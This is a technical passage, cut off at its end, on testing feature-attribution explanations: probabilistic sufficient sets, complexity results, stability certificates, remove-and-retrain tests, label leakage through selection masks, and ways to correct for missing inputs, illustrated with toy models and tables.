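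Adding a feature to a set that reaches level p can drop the set below p, which cannot happen with a guaranteed set. For example, take the model f = x₁ or not x₂, which outputs 0 only at (0,1), and the input (1,1).

| Features kept | Matching inputs | Share that preserve the output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 3/4 |
| {2} | (0,1) and (1,1) | 1/2 |
| {1} | (1,0) and (1,1) | 1 |
| {1,2} | (1,1) | 1 |

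Fixing x₂ = 1 lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2 because it excludes the inputs where "not x₂" alone produces the output 1. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. A set of pixels covering the cat becomes less sufficient for the answer "cat" when it also includes pixels of the dog.

Remove-and-verify can therefore return a set that is not minimal. Suppose p = 0.7 and the algorithm removes feature 1 first. Keeping only feature 2 gives a probability of 1/2, which is below p, so the algorithm restores feature 1. It then removes feature 2, because feature 1 alone gives a probability of 1, and returns {1}. But the empty set also passes, with a probability of 3/4, so {1} is not minimal.

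A second pass would fix this case by dropping feature 1, but even repeated passes can stop at a larger set than necessary. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features at the input (1,1,1). The model outputs 0 if exactly two features are 1, and 1 otherwise. Keeping all three features preserves the output with certainty, keeping one or two preserves it with probability 1/2, and keeping none preserves it with probability 5/8. At p = 5/8, removing any one feature leaves an insufficient set, so the algorithm returns all three features although the empty set is sufficient.

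### What a joint probability measures

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, avoid the problem by bounding a different probability:

Pr[f(z) ≠ f(x) and z_S = x_S] ≤ a chosen limit.

This is a joint probability, the share of *all* inputs that match x on S and get a different class. Adding a feature to S never adds matching inputs, so it never raises the joint probability. In the two-feature model, the joint probability is 1/4 for the empty set and for {2}, and 0 for the two sets that contain feature 1. Removing features one at a time therefore returns a minimal set by this criterion, and for decision trees it takes polynomial time.

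A set of features can have a small joint error and still be unreliable for the inputs it applies to. Izza and colleagues consider a tree with nine binary features, limit the joint error to 0.03, and find the set {1,9}, which has a joint error of 0.0273. They conclude that more than 97 percent of the inputs that match on features 1 and 9 get the same class. But only a quarter of all inputs match on both, so the error among those is 4 × 0.0273, or about 0.11, and the correct figure is 89 percent.

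The gap doubles with each binary feature added to the set. Any six binary features match only 1/64 of all inputs, which is below 0.03, so every set of six passes regardless of the model.

The experiments show the same gap. The table gives the average number of features in a set, followed by the set's average precision in percent, for four of the five datasets. It also includes Anchors, with a target of 95 percent, for comparison.

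| Dataset | Joint limit 0 | Joint limit 0.01 | Joint limit 0.05 | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5.1 / 100 | 3.3 / 85.7 | 1.9 / 77.7 | 5.3 / 87.8 |
| ann-thyroid | 3.9 / 100 | 1.4 / 96.9 | 0.1 / 95.2 | 1.3 / 96.4 |
| fars | 5.9 / 100 | 2.0 / 75.2 | 1.7 / 58.6 | 9.0 / 73.5 |
| kddcup | 11.4 / 100 | 4.4 / 53.7 | 2.8 / 38.7 | 2.6 / 23.1 |

On kddcup, a joint limit of 1 percent gives a precision of only about 54 percent. Izza and colleagues' method is much faster than Anchors, averaging under a second per explanation on every dataset. Anchors also missed its target on three of these four datasets, probably because the evaluation drew the other features from a different distribution than the search did.

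### The cost of an exact answer

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for every threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a Boolean circuit has a probabilistic sufficient set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete. The NP part comes from searching the many candidate sets, and the PP part from judging whether enough completions of each candidate preserve the output. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so the problem is at least as hard for them.

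In practice, checking a candidate set is easier than finding a small one. If the check only needs to distinguish sets that reach p from sets that fall short by more than 0.1, 220 random completions are enough to classify a set correctly with probability at least 2/3, and more samples reduce the chance of error. Finding a small set remains hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α > 0, where d is the number of features. Keeping every feature already guarantees a factor of d, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better one.

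For a decision tree, the probabilities are easy to compute exactly by adding up the shares of inputs that follow each path. But Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest set, or even a subset-minimal one. At p = 1, by contrast, remove-and-verify finds a subset-minimal set quickly. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that approximating the smallest size is also hard, because it is NP-hard to distinguish trees that have a very small, very reliable set from trees in which even moderately reliable sets need almost all the features.

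One exception is monotonic trees, for which Arenas and colleagues prove that this kind of problem is tractable. If a monotonic model outputs 1, fixing a feature at 1 can only make that output more likely, and fixing one at 0 can only make it less likely. An algorithm can therefore discard all the features with value 0 and then remove the others one at a time. Arenas and colleagues also solved practical instances for ordinary trees with general-purpose logic solvers. According to Koriche and colleagues, the other main positive result is for linear models, where a relaxed version of the problem has an efficient approximation.

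### Averaging over all inputs

The difficulty largely disappears if the same set of features has to work on average over all inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a set globally sufficient at level p if

E over x of Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S] ≥ p,

where x and z both come from D. They prove that this average never falls when the set gains a feature, whatever the distribution. The two-feature model shows why. The table gives the probability of preserving each input's own output.

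| Input | Output | No features kept | x₂ kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0,0) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Fixing x₂ hurts the input (1,1), but it helps (0,1) by the same amount and the other two inputs as well.

In general, keeping another feature can't lower the average probability that two inputs with the same kept values belong to the same class. Among all the inputs that share the same kept values, let q_c be the share in class c. Two random members of this group belong to the same class with probability Σ q_c². Keeping another feature splits the group into subgroups, whose class shares, weighted by subgroup size, average to the original q_c. Since the average of squares is never less than the square of the average, the weighted average of Σ q_c² over the subgroups is at least as large as its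 value for the original group. The probability for a single input can still fall, because that input may end up in a subgroup where its class is rarer.

Removing features one at a time therefore returns a subset-minimal set for the averaged criterion. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If D is a fixed dataset, it also takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. But finding a subset-minimal set for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset.

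To find a small set, Bassan, Huang and Katz start with no features and repeatedly add the one that raises the average most. With a fixed dataset and independent features, the resulting set is within a constant factor of the smallest possible size. This guarantee relies on each feature adding at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one, which holds if the features are independent. In the table's model, keeping x₁ raises the average by 0.125 if it is the first feature and by 0.25 if x₂ is already there. Features in real datasets are rarely independent, so this guarantee is harder to apply than the result for subset-minimal sets. For a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one example.

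The averaged criterion suits a developer who wants to know which columns a model generally needs, but not an applicant who asks about one refusal. For example, the set {2} is sufficient on average at p = 0.75, but at (1,1) it preserves the output only half the time.

### Stability when more features return

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) measure what happens when some of the removed features are restored. In one photograph, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

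The stability rate at radius r is the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r more features are added to the selected ones. Every possible set of added features is equally likely, so most sets are close to the maximum size. With 147 unselected patches and r = 2, almost 99 percent of the possible sets contain exactly two patches.

The stability rate compares each prediction with the prediction for the selected features alone, not with the prediction for the full input. A selection can therefore be perfectly stable for the wrong class. For example, if a network classifies a mostly black photograph as "maze" and adding a few more patches doesn't change that, the stability rate is high even though the selection fails a retention test.

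Estimating the rate requires only random additions and runs of the model:

1. Draw N additions at random, each with at most r features.
2. Run the model on the selected features plus each addition.
3. Report the share of runs that give the same class as the selected features alone.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives the number of runs needed:

N ≥ ln(2/a) / (2t²),

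where t is the acceptable error and a is the acceptable probability of a larger one. For an error of 0.1 at 90 percent confidence, both are 0.1, and N must be at least ln(20)/0.02 ≈ 149.8, so 150 runs are enough. If 120 of them keep the prediction, the estimate is 0.80 and the true rate is between 0.70 and 0.90 with at least 90 percent confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 600 runs. The number of features doesn't affect N.

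If every run keeps the prediction, a smaller sample supports a similar claim. For example, 22 unchanged runs give 90 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of additions change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard" stability, which normally means that no addition changes the prediction. Their certificate is weaker because it allows exceptions that the sample missed.

Both bounds also assume that the set was fixed before sampling. An experimenter who tests many sets and reports the most stable one needs to retest it on a fresh sample, because it may have appeared most stable partly by chance.

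### Results for images and text

Jin and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and on 10,653 tweets. They used a vision transformer and two ResNets for the images and RoBERTa for the text. They selected the top 25 percent of features from each attribution.

On the vision models, LIME and SHAP gave the most stable selections. The gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were less stable, and random selections were the least stable. On RoBERTa, the differences between methods were much smaller. On these models, the test therefore distinguishes between attributions better for images than for text.

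Earlier stability certificates required smoothing, which replaces the model's output with its average over many randomly masked copies of the input. Each feature stays in a copy with probability λ, so a lower λ means stronger smoothing. These certificates cover at most 1/(2λ) added features, or two at λ = 0.25, and smoothing that strong lowers accuracy considerably. The sampling certificate works on the original model and gave informative results when many more features were added.

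Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the ResNets, with little loss of accuracy. As smoothing increased, the transformers lost accuracy more gradually than the ResNets, which Jin and colleagues attribute to random masking in the transformers' training.

Smoothing helps because an effect that needs several features together appears only in copies that keep all of them, so at λ = 0.5 the contribution of a three-way interaction shrinks to an eighth. Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and their lower bound on the stability rate by λ, so a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.9 at λ = 0.5. The actual rate may not improve by that much. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a developer has to deploy that model to benefit from it.

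### The distribution behind the probability

A probability of preserving the output means little unless we know the distribution of the other features. The table shows how the two-feature model's results at (1,1) depend on that distribution.

| Distribution of the features | No features kept | {2} kept | {1} kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0 and 1 equally likely | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Independent, each keeps its original value 90% of the time | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1 |
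| 0 and 1 equally likely, but the features agree 90% of the time | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |

At p = 0.9, feature 1 is needed under the first distribution, while the empty set is sufficient under the other two. The distribution in the second row belongs to a family that Koriche and colleagues use, in which an input becomes less likely with every feature that differs from the original. The user has to choose a parameter that sets how quickly the probability falls. Concentrating D around the original input makes high values of p easier to reach, much as a small radius makes exact guarantees easier to obtain.

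Independence is convenient because the kept features carry no information about the others, so marginal and conditional sampling agree. Independence also helps to reveal which features the model uses, as in the example of rent and income. Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a boat classifier that actually recognises water. Keeping the boat preserves the classifier's prediction if D contains only realistic pictures, but not if D ignores the connection between boats and water.

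Anchors replaces the removed features differently for each kind of data. For tables, it uses marginal sampling and takes all the replacement values from a single example, which preserves the links among the removed features. For images, it lays another photograph over the removed regions, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is quite unrealistic. Their classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90 percent confidence when the dog's features appeared under water or on a human body.

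A set that passes under one distribution can fail under another. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) ran Anchors on networks that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application. They rechecked the anchors with the other features drawn uniformly at random. On three of the four event logs, 9 to 17 percent of the anchors passed. On the fourth, 52 percent passed, but Anchors had found a rule for only 4 percent of the predictions within its ten-minute limit. If Anchors drew values from the data during its search, as it normally does for tabular data, the change of distribution may partly explain the low pass rates.

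Using a real dataset as D avoids invented combinations of feature values, but rare values can make a set of features count as sufficient even if the model ignores those features. If every row has a different applicant number, keeping that number leaves only the original row as a match, so the output is preserved with probability 1. Precise incomes or timestamps can have nearly the same effect. Drawing more samples from the dataset doesn't help, since it reduces only the sampling error. Checking the set under a second distribution can expose the problem.

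## Retraining on incomplete inputs and answers leaked by the selection

Altered inputs can distort a removal test because they are unlike the model's training data. One way to prevent this is to train a model on incomplete inputs. But the model can also learn to predict the answer from *which* features are missing, and much of the work on retraining deals with this side effect.

### Remove and retrain

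Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It tests an attribution method on a whole dataset at once:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
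4. Repeat this with other percentages, training five networks for each.

Lower accuracy counts as better, because it suggests that the attribution found the pixels that carry the information.

The argument for retraining relies largely on one comparison. Randomly removing 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on full photographs from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information, and the original network failed mostly because the images were unfamiliar.

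Under ROAR, several popular attributions, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than a random order of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, did worse than a single gradient. Two variants did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

### A different model

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained model isn't the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) consider it a reason to doubt that retraining solves the problem.

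Suppose the lender's model uses only income, and rent closely follows income in the data. A correct attribution ranks income first. ROAR removes the income column and trains a new model, which learns to use rent and is nearly as accurate as before, so the correct attribution scores poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues expect to detect such redundancy by removing larger and larger shares of the columns, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the duplicates are gone. But a correct attribution assigns rent zero, so ROAR removes it among the last columns.

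Their own toy experiment shows the same gap between model and data. They generated 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed features in the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features. The team concluded that only ROAR had revealed that the ranking was bad.

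The formula used to generate the data suggests that the original model did rely on the 12 signal-free features, as the test without retraining indicated. All 16 features contain a share of the same random noise, so the best linear model uses those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it. For example, if x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly and depends on x₂ as much as on x₁. ROAR was also correct that retrained models can do without the 12 features, because the other four contain different amounts of the noise, which is enough to cancel it.

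### When the shape of the gap gives the answer

Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR paints over it in grey. The pictures used for retraining no longer show the object, but the new network can learn that a grey patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays at 100 percent, so the good attribution gets the worst possible score.

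Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example and analyse the leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. What the altered images reveal about the class limits how accurate a retrained network can be. It breaks down as follows:

information in the altered image = pixel information + mask information − mitigator

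Pixel information, the quantity ROAR is meant to measure, is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class to someone who already knows which pixels are missing. Mask information is what the shape of the gap reveals about the class on its own. The mitigator is what the shape would add for someone who has already seen the altered image. If the gap is plainly visible, its shape adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information leaks.

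With two equally likely sides, the class is worth one bit:

| What fills the gap | Pixel information | Mask information | Mitigator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Background that hides the gap perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To measure the leak on real data, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the masks of CIFAR-10 photographs. These masks are black-and-white patterns that show which pixels an attribution had selected. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network classified almost 80 percent of the images correctly, compared with 85 percent with the full photographs. A small network could also identify almost perfectly which pixels had been filled with a fixed colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

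Leakage may also explain why some attributions do no better than a random order under ROAR. A mask that follows the outline of an object reveals a lot about the class, unlike a random mask, which reveals nothing.

### Hiding the gap

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues replace the removed pixels in a way that makes the gap harder to detect. Their method, noisy linear imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are missing too, their values are unknowns in the same system of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their exact averages. Unlike blurring, it uses none of the removed values.

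They checked the effect by ranking eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
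| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, a smoothed version of integrated gradients ranked worst of four related methods in one removal order and best in the other.

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it hardly changed the ranking under the new rule. Their test, called ROAD for "remove and debias", takes less than 1 percent of ROAR's computing time. It also uses the original model instead of a retrained one, which answers the main objection to ROAR. But agreement between rankings doesn't show that they are correct, because tests that share a bias also agree. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement between the two removal orders may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant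 ones.

### Blurred maps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found a bias that both tests share. Their argument uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source. If someone alters an attribution without consulting the model, the result can't contain more information about the model than the original attribution did. A test of faithfulness should therefore be suspect if such alterations routinely improve the score.

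They first prove that this can happen, using an example in which two features are independent coin flips and the label equals the first. One model relies on feature 1 and another on feature 2, and a correct attribution identifies the feature each model uses. Removing that feature and retraining gives 50 percent accuracy for the first model and 100 percent for the second, an average of 75 percent. A rule that always selects feature 1 contains no information about either model, yet accuracy after removal and retraining is 50 percent for both, so the rule scores better on ROAR than the correct attribution.

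In practice, the problem concerns the shape of the mask. Song and colleagues removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle from the bird photographs in CUB-200, then retrained. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

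Neither mask depends on any model, but the rectangle would score much better, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that scattered gaps remove little information.

They then blurred real attributions with two standard image filters and repeated the tests on three datasets, with nine kinds of attribution map and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of the 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. Under ROAD the counts were 76 and 78, so hiding the missing pixels did not eliminate the bias. Hiding them may even add to it, because averaging neighbours restores an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly but can't restore the middle of a large hole. Without added blurring, mask smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

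The theorem doesn't settle whether blurring makes an attribution worse. Averaging several thermometer readings adds no information either, but the average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. If pixel scores are noisy, blurring may likewise improve their ranking. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a flaw because it has no information to clean up. It also suggests that random blocks of similar size are a fairer control for a smooth attribution than the usual random pixels. Song and colleagues themselves recommend reporting mask smoothness alongside the scores.

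### Dependence on coordinates

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR either removes a pixel completely or leaves it intact. If one intact feature is enough to separate the classes, accuracy can't fall until every such feature is gone, whatever order they are removed in. The outcome also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. Two classes may differ in 64 features, but in rotated coordinates the same difference can lie along a single axis, so removing one feature eliminates it.

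In their experiment, each input has 64 features, all centred on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. A single feature is enough to classify about 97 percent of inputs correctly. The team mixed the correct attribution with increasing amounts of noise and scored each mixture with ROAR and ROAD. Neither method's score changed as the noise increased.

GOAR instead treats the attribution as a direction. It shifts the whole input a short way against that direction, then further, and retrains at each stage. The shift can leave a visible pattern that a retrained network can use to predict the class, so before retraining, a diffusion model cleans the shifted input to make it look like real data again. Without this cleaning, every attribution method scored worse than a random direction, probably because of the same kind of leak that Rong and colleagues found.

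GOAR ranked the noisy mixtures correctly. On tabular data where a simple model, such as a logistic regression, identified the important features, its scores also agreed with those known features far better than ROAR's did. On the Adult census data, the correlation with the overlap between selected and known features was 0.97 for GOAR and −0.75 for ROAR. But if the known features come from the weights of a logistic regression, this comparison favours gradients, which reproduce those weights up to scale. The gradient and SmoothGrad scored highest under GOAR on every real dataset in the study.

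Subtracting an attribution from an image also makes sense only if the scores describe a change to the image, whereas integrated gradients returns contributions to the output. Park and colleagues accept that removing whole pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank pixels. The question is then about particular coordinates, so the answer can depend on them, as it can when a lender has to name the columns behind a refusal.

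### Selections that carry the answer

A leak makes a good attribution look bad in ROAR, but it can make an empty explanation look perfect in a retention test. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues studied the retention case in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), for systems made of two networks. A selector sees the whole input and chooses which features to keep, and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. When the two train together, the selector can classify the input itself and signal the class to the predictor through its choice of features.

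In a simple example, each input has three features with values 0 or 1. The label equals x₁, while x₂ and x₃ are coin flips independent of it. The selector keeps x₂ when the label is 0 and x₃ when the label is 1.

| Input | Label | Feature kept | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1) | 0 | x₂ | (–, 0, –) |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | x₂ | (–, 1, –) |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | x₃ | (–, –, 1) |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | x₃ | (–, –, 0) |

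The predictor uses only which position is filled, not the value there, so it is always right. A user would see a one-feature explanation and perfect accuracy, but that feature is irrelevant and the explanation omits x₁. Retraining a fresh model on the selected features doesn't reveal the problem, because the new model learns the same mapping from position to answer.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, joint training with a penalty on the number of features ends up selecting at most one feature per input. Real systems come close to this result. For example, the L2X method kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and its predictor still reached 96.0 percent accuracy.

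Less obviously, a selector can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level (a sign of heart damage) may mean that heart imaging predicts survival, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. If the selector keeps the heart imaging, the predictor can infer that troponin was abnormal, so the selector can omit troponin without making the prediction worse. In artificial data with such a switching feature, jointly trained systems selected that feature for only 24 to 62 percent of inputs, although it mattered for all of them.

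### An evaluator trained on random masks

EVAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, uses a separate evaluator network. Training removes each feature from the evaluator's input with probability ½, regardless of the input's content. Which features are missing therefore gives no information about the label, and the evaluator has to learn to predict the label from the visible values. A selection method's score is the evaluator's accuracy on the features the method keeps.

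In the three-feature example, x₂ alone appeared equally often with each label during the evaluator's training, so the evaluator's accuracy on the coded selections is 50 percent. Its accuracy is 100 percent when a selector keeps x₁. On the handwritten digits, the evaluator's accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4 percent, about the same as guessing. The team also built a selector called REAL-X, whose predictor is trained on random masks so that the selector and predictor can't learn a shared code. Accuracy on REAL-X's selections was 93.8 percent with its own predictor and 86.7 percent with the evaluator. In the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the switching feature.

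Training an evaluator on random masks doesn't prepare it for every selection. A digit has 784 pixels, and hiding each with probability ½ nearly always leaves between 350 and 435 visible. An image with one visible pixel is therefore as unlike the evaluator's training data as a blacked-out photograph is unlike an ordinary classifier's. The low score for L2X is still believable, because no single pixel can identify a digit, but a low score for a small selection that doesn't leak the answer might partly reflect the lack of similar training examples.

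Hase and colleagues object to EVAL-X, as others do to ROAR, because the evaluator is not the model that made the prediction. EVAL-X measures whether the kept features predict the label, but the original model may have used other features.

### Raising the scores on purpose

Hsia and colleagues exploited this weakness and a similar one in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. To exploit the second, they put a wrapper around a text classifier. A second network, the case detector, checks whether the input is a complete text, only the selected words, or a text with the selected words removed. The wrapper sends complete texts to the original classifier. It outputs full confidence in the class if the input contains only the selected words, and zero if those words are missing.

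Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 after the selected words are removed. Comprehensiveness is then 0.3. With the wrapper, the second probability becomes 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the highest value possible for that prediction. The table gives the average comprehensiveness for film reviews (Movies) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), with the top 10 percent of words selected.

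| Source of the selection | Movies | Movies, with wrapper | BoolQ | BoolQ, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The quality of the predictions on complete texts was the same with and without the wrapper. Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ, because the classifier was already confident when it saw only the selected words. Random words with the wrapper beat every real attribution without it. (The published results for random words are identical on both datasets, so one set may be a copying error.)

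The scores still describe the wrapped model correctly, but they show nothing about how it handles complete texts. The wrapper helps a developer who controls the model, as in the earlier case of a model whose use of race is hidden, but not someone who proposes a new attribution method for a fixed model.

To pass EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues selected words using the predicted label, without looking at how the model had reached it. For a review that the model called positive, they kept the words most typical of positive reviews in the training data. They counted a selection as caught if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10 percent below the model's 92.5 percent. With five words per review, the evaluator reached 77.6 percent, so those selections were caught. With ten words it reached 83.7 percent, which passes, and with 100 words it nearly matched the model.

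Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by trying single words until one produces the desired label. For the case without access, the team trained four models to imitate the evaluator and chose words by combining their votes. These selections passed on accuracy when they contained 50 or more words.

EVAL-X can detect a selector that encodes the answer in meaningless features, like the coin flips above, but not one that selects real evidence the model didn't use. For example, many reviews contain both praise and complaints, and in those a selector with access to the verdict can always select the passages that match it.

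### Training on incomplete inputs from the start

Hase and colleagues train the deployed model on both full and incomplete texts so that they can test that same model. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its words. Because the words are chosen at random, the pattern of gaps doesn't reveal the label, and the range of percentages gets the model used to small selections too.

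Across six datasets, accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement rule, which had mattered a great deal before, made almost no difference.

The explanation scores often got worse. The best selections found by random search scored up to 24.2 points lower on comprehensiveness, and 16.9 points worse on sufficiency for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a fragment that pushes confidence to 0 or 1 when fragments are unfamiliar to the model. Some of the high scores for ordinary models therefore probably come from unfamiliar inputs.

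This is the most direct of the remedies, but only people who can train the model can use it, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that it removes every influence of the random starting weights. It can also bring back the problem with rent and income. A lender's model trained on incomplete applications may learn to use rent whenever income is missing, even if it ignores rent on complete ones. Rent would then appear nearly sufficient in a retention test because the model uses it only when income is missing.

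### Correcting the outputs

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* leaves the model as it is and corrects its outputs on incomplete inputs. If z is the list of raw class scores, the method, called MCal, replaces it with

W·z + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, one per class. Training uses pairs of complete and incomplete versions of the same input, and adjusts W and b so that the corrected answer for the incomplete version matches the model's own answer for the complete one. With two classes there are only six numbers to fit, and the optimisation can't get stuck in a poor solution. Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing features works better than using one for all.

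On chest X-rays, MCal lowered the measure of missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Retraining the network on incomplete images lowered it to 0.027, and using a vision transformer adapted to skip the missing patches lowered it only to 0.150. On brain scans, retraining did better than MCal. MCal also needs the raw class scores, which some commercial language models don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes.

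The low bias is partly a result of how the correction is fitted. Fitting b makes the average corrected probability of each class equal to that class's share of the answers on complete inputs, and the bias measure compares almost the same two quantities. The training target is also the answer for the complete scan, even when the mask hides the tumour. Suppose blacking out half of a scan lowers the score for "tumour" by 2. The correction can add 2 back, but it uses only the scores, so it does the same when the black patches cover the tumour and the lower score was justified.

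*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* also reports that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans had better sufficiency scores after the correction. MCal trains the outputs on incomplete inputs to match those on complete ones. Sufficiency measures that same match, so the scores could improve even if the explanations did not. The wrapper of Hsia and colleagues has a similar effect, although MCal is not intended to inflate scores. A more informative check would be to mask only the tumour and see whether the corrected model still drops its "tumour" prediction.

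## Comparing attribution methods

Attribution methods compute different quantities, so they can give different attributions for the same prediction even when each is calculated correctly. Methods score better on removal and retention tests when the quantity they compute is closer to what the test measures.

### What each method computes

A gradient score is the rate at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value. It is most similar to a removal test that replaces the feature with a value barely different from the original. The gradient gives no information about larger changes, such as blacking out a white pixel.

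Integrated gradients uses a straight path from a reference x′ to the input x:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A feature that equals its reference value gets 0, so with a black reference, black pixels score 0 even in a photograph of a black ski mask. All features move together from fully removed to fully restored, so the scores mix the removal and retention questions.

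Occlusion scores each feature by a removal test of that feature alone.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, using the restricted prediction as the output. If a feature is the first to join the kept set, the change in output measures its effect alone, as in a retention test. If it joins last, the change is its occlusion score. SHAP averages the changes across these two cases and all those in between.

Learned-mask methods use optimisation to search directly for a small set of features. Most search for features that preserve the model's output when only those features are kept. Some optimise a new mask for every input, while others train a second network to produce masks.

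The "and" and "or" models show how these methods differ. Both have gradients when written as x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The table gives the results at (1,1), with 0 as both the reference and the replacement value.

| Method | "and" model | "or" model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| SHAP | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Smallest mask that preserves the output | both features | either feature |

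The first section showed that removing one feature at a time finds no relevant features in the "or" model, and that Shapley values don't distinguish the two models. Gradients also find no relevant features in the "or" model, and integrated gradients also fail to distinguish the models. The mask does distinguish them, but in the "or" model it shows only one of two equally good features.

### Noise references and generated paths

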